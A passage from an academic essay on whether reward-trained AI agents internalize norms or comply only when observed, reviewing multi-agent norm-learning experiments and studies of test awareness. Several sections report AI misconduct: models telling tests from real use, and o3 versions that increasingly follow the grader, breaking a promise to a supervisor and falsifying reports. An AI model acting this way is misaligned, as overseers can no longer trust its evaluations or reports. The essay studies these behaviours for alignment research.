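Developers also state norms in documents that models read and reason about before acting. Baum and colleagues accept that this text matters, since editing it can change what an agent does without retraining. But they reject the objection that the text lets a norm reach an agent as a rule and not only as a penalty, saying that this "mistakes an input for a channel". How an agent gets from the text to an action depends on its weights, which training adjusts according to scored behaviour alone. An agent that treats the text as binding and one that follows it only when doing so is rewarded will act alike wherever the grader would notice a difference.

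This reply is stronger against text that an agent reads while acting than against text used to train it. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce documents or example answers, and nobody scores its conduct. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that this attaches no penalty to violations, so their premise about penalties does not apply. They also mention that later Anthropic models reportedly scored zero on the blackmail test after training on documents about the company's principles and stories about ethical AI. They count this result only as evidence about situations where someone would notice a violation. That may be right, but it relies on their premise about detection, not the one about penalties.

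Training an agent only with rewards does not determine what form its motives take. Natural selection also works through a single quantity, fitness, yet in Gintis's model it produces people who want to follow norms that lower their own fitness. An artificial agent might also comply out of something like habit, without weighing anything. Baum and colleagues allow that something like a genuine constraint could emerge inside a network. They claim only that training does not select for it and that observers cannot detect it from behaviour.

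The claim about behaviour seems too strong. An agent's compliance in a test is some evidence of how it acts unobserved, unless it recognised the test. Models recognise tests imperfectly. In a study that Baum and colleagues cite, the best model scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tests therefore still provide some evidence, though it is weak and will get weaker as models improve.

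### Can an internalized norm have a price?

Suppose the trained email agent assigns a penalty of 10 to disclosing a message, on the same scale as the value of a deal. The table compares three agents.

| Agent | Deal worth 4, observed | Deal worth 4, unobserved | Deal worth 40, observed or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the cost only when it expects someone to notice | Keeps the secret | Discloses | Discloses |
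| Counts the cost everywhere | Keeps the secret | Keeps the secret | Discloses |
| Gives the deal no weight as a reason to disclose | Keeps the secret | Keeps the secret | Keeps the secret |

Under Aronfreed's definition, the first agent has not internalized the norm, but the second has, because its compliance does not depend on external outcomes. The second agent will still disclose if the deal is large enough. Baum and colleagues count only the third agent as holding a norm in the full sense.

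Aronfreed's definition of internalization is the better one. A driver who respects red lights but crosses one to save an injured passenger has still internalized the rule. However, the definition does not specify how much pressure a norm can withstand. An agent that assigns a cost of 0.1 to disclosing secrets in every situation would satisfy it and still disclose them to get almost any deal. A full description of an internalized norm should therefore include its strength and the kinds of reason that can override it, as well as its independence from enforcement.

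An agent's openness to a high enough bid is therefore a good reason not to trust it with important secrets, but not a reason to deny that it has internalized the norm. In the argument about prices, only the premises about detection and goal pressure count against internalization. They suggest that training may favour the first agent over the second, but do not show that it can never produce the second.

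The definition is also too easy to satisfy when developers fix a model's weights before releasing it. The model receives no further reward, but it can't unlearn anything either, so all its learned behaviour persists, including any tendency to comply only when observed. Anagnou and Salge accept that training by human feedback is a kind of social maintenance, and that the model still acts as though pleasing the user mattered to it after the reward has gone. Persistence is more informative in an agent that keeps learning, because it could lose the behaviour.

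### An agent that supplies its own reward

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built a test of this kind. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. A caregiver gives it 0.4 units of reward whenever it reaches a green square, and it loses 0.045 units for each step forward. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves. An ordinary reinforcement learner keeps learning, and because moving now only loses it reward, it soon stops going to the green square.

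A second kind of agent uses the caregiver's rewards to train an internal social reward model, a neural network that predicts how much the caregiver would reward an action in a given situation. Its utility is

*U* = *R*ₑ + *P* × *R*ₛ + (1 − *P*) × *R*ᵢ

where *R*ₑ is the reward or cost from the environment, *R*ₛ the caregiver's reward and *R*ᵢ the predicted reward. *P* is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. After the caregiver left, these agents did as well as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

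Some of this persistence is built in, since the formula switches on the internal reward as soon as the caregiver leaves. The other results are more informative:

- Agents that had trained with one obstacle then faced grids with five. Those that kept learning from the internal reward did significantly better than agents with frozen weights, and not significantly worse than agents that learned from the caregiver's true rewards.
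- In a two-player version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when the *other* player reached the green square, which required the agent to move a boulder. Agents with an internal reward kept helping after the caregiver had gone.
- When the internal model had only a twelfth of the usual training data, agents earned more and more internal reward by moving in loops, while reaching the green square less often.

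The loops show that an agent can internalize the wrong thing, a failure that EMIL-I-A's count of repeated decisions cannot represent. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out a related risk in the boulder game, where an agent rewarded by the caregiver for moving the boulder would learn to value moving boulders instead of helping.

These agents meet a demanding form of Aronfreed's definition, since they keep complying while they are still learning. Their disposition is closest to an internalized goal, because they have no belief that anyone requires them to reach the square and would keep going there even if the absent caregiver changed its mind. But a larger reward would override this goal. Ignoring steps and delays, a reward of 0.5 for going elsewhere would outweigh the 0.4 for the green square. Training by reward can therefore produce internalization in the classic sense without producing the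 kind of norm that Baum and colleagues want.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare their design to training language models with human feedback, where people's ratings train a reward model that then trains the language model. But developers normally use that reward model only during training, whereas these agents keep theirs afterward. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) is also more cautious about persistence. In its evolutionary model, where selection copies agents according to their actions, socialization takes time and can be reversed, although accumulated experience makes reversal harder.

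### Learning from penalties that everyone can see

Most groups have no caregiver, so a newcomer has to work out the norm from scattered penalties. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), every agent learns from all the penalties in its group, including those given to other agents. The penalty is a zap from a beam, with no message attached. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards reduces its reward by 10 units.

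Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that predicts from a scene in which one agent could zap another whether the group would disapprove. The agent gains an internal reward for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and loses twice as much for zapping when it does not. The internal reward therefore encourages agents to punish as the group does. They learn to comply because complying gets them zapped less.

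Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in two games. In the first, agents plant and eat berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. In the second, apples grow only if agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. Compared with ordinary learners, groups with classifiers concentrated more on a single colour or kind of pollution, and they earned more even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. They zapped each other at least as often, so the benefit came from zapping for different reasons. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred.

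The classifier worked only if the researchers stopped training it. When training continued, earnings rose at first and then fell. This may be because once a group has suppressed a behaviour, nobody punishes it any more, so the classifier stops labelling it as disapproved of.

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents enforce the norm for its own sake but comply only to avoid being zapped, whereas Castelfranchi derives both enforcement and compliance from one goal. If zaps no longer carried a penalty, agents that were still learning would probably stop complying but continue to punish others. Vinitsky and colleagues did not test this. A designer could add an internal penalty whenever an agent does something its own classifier labels as disapproved. This would combine Vinitsky and colleagues' way of learning a norm with Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's way of complying with it.

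Later work has made more progress on how agents learn what a norm requires than on how they acquire a motive to follow it. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents infer explicit rules, which takes far less experience than trial and error, but the paper leaves open what would motivate them to follow those rules. The agents in *Normative Modules* (2024) learn which institution's rules the community enforces with sanctions.

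Penalties alone have been a poor way to teach norms. *NormGym* trained agents from scratch for a million steps on each norm, subtracting a penalty for every violation. The agents completed their task without a violation in 8% or 12.7% of episodes, depending on the type of network, and in only 2% when the layout was new. Without penalties for violations and collisions, agents with one of the two network types completed every task, so the penalties seem to have disrupted the task more than they taught the norm.

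Leibo and Vezhnevets, who worked on the 2021 agents, have since moved away from treating a sanction as a number to maximize or avoid. In Leibo and colleagues' theory of appropriateness, a sanction is information in an agent's context that makes a previously favoured action less likely than an alternative. This is closer to Castelfranchi's view of penalties as messages, and it more easily explains how bystanders learn from sanctions.

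### When the grader and the developer disagree

An agent may also learn to please whoever gives the reward, without adopting what the reward was meant to teach. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3. All four came from one reinforcement-learning run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training.

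A model that reads about a grader's preferences in its instructions may infer that it is being tested. The researchers therefore trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader preferred one thing and another party preferred the opposite. They trained other copies on documents with the two preferences swapped. The difference in behaviour between the two sets of copies shows whose preference the model follows.

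The researchers began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested which style the model used when the grader's preference conflicted with users' preferences, those of OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model followed the grader more often in all three kinds of conflict, while their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear in some evaluations and small or uncertain in others.

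They then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
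| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern. Unlike tests that only end enforcement, this method changes the belief about enforcement itself. The late version behaved roughly as though it had the goal

R-Goal *model keep-promise* (BEL *model* (the grader rewards honesty))

which is the goal of an agent that avoids sanctions. The trend is also the opposite of what happens in EMIL-I-A, where an agent that complies out of fear for long enough can internalize the norm. In this run, more training made behaviour depend more on the grader. One explanation is that pleasing the grader earns reward in almost any task. The toy model in *Physics of RL* likewise suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking likelier to emerge.

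A model trained by reward may therefore score high on honesty because of what it believes about the grader, and further training with the same rewards may not correct this. But the evidence comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. These versions also had no safety training, which would have included training for honesty, so the study does not show what happens when developers reward honesty itself.

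The experiment also lacked a condition in which the model believed that the grader neither rewarded nor penalized honesty, which would be the closest equivalent to the student's weekend away. If a model trained to be honest still kept its promise in that condition, this would be much better evidence of internalization than if it rarely broke promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.
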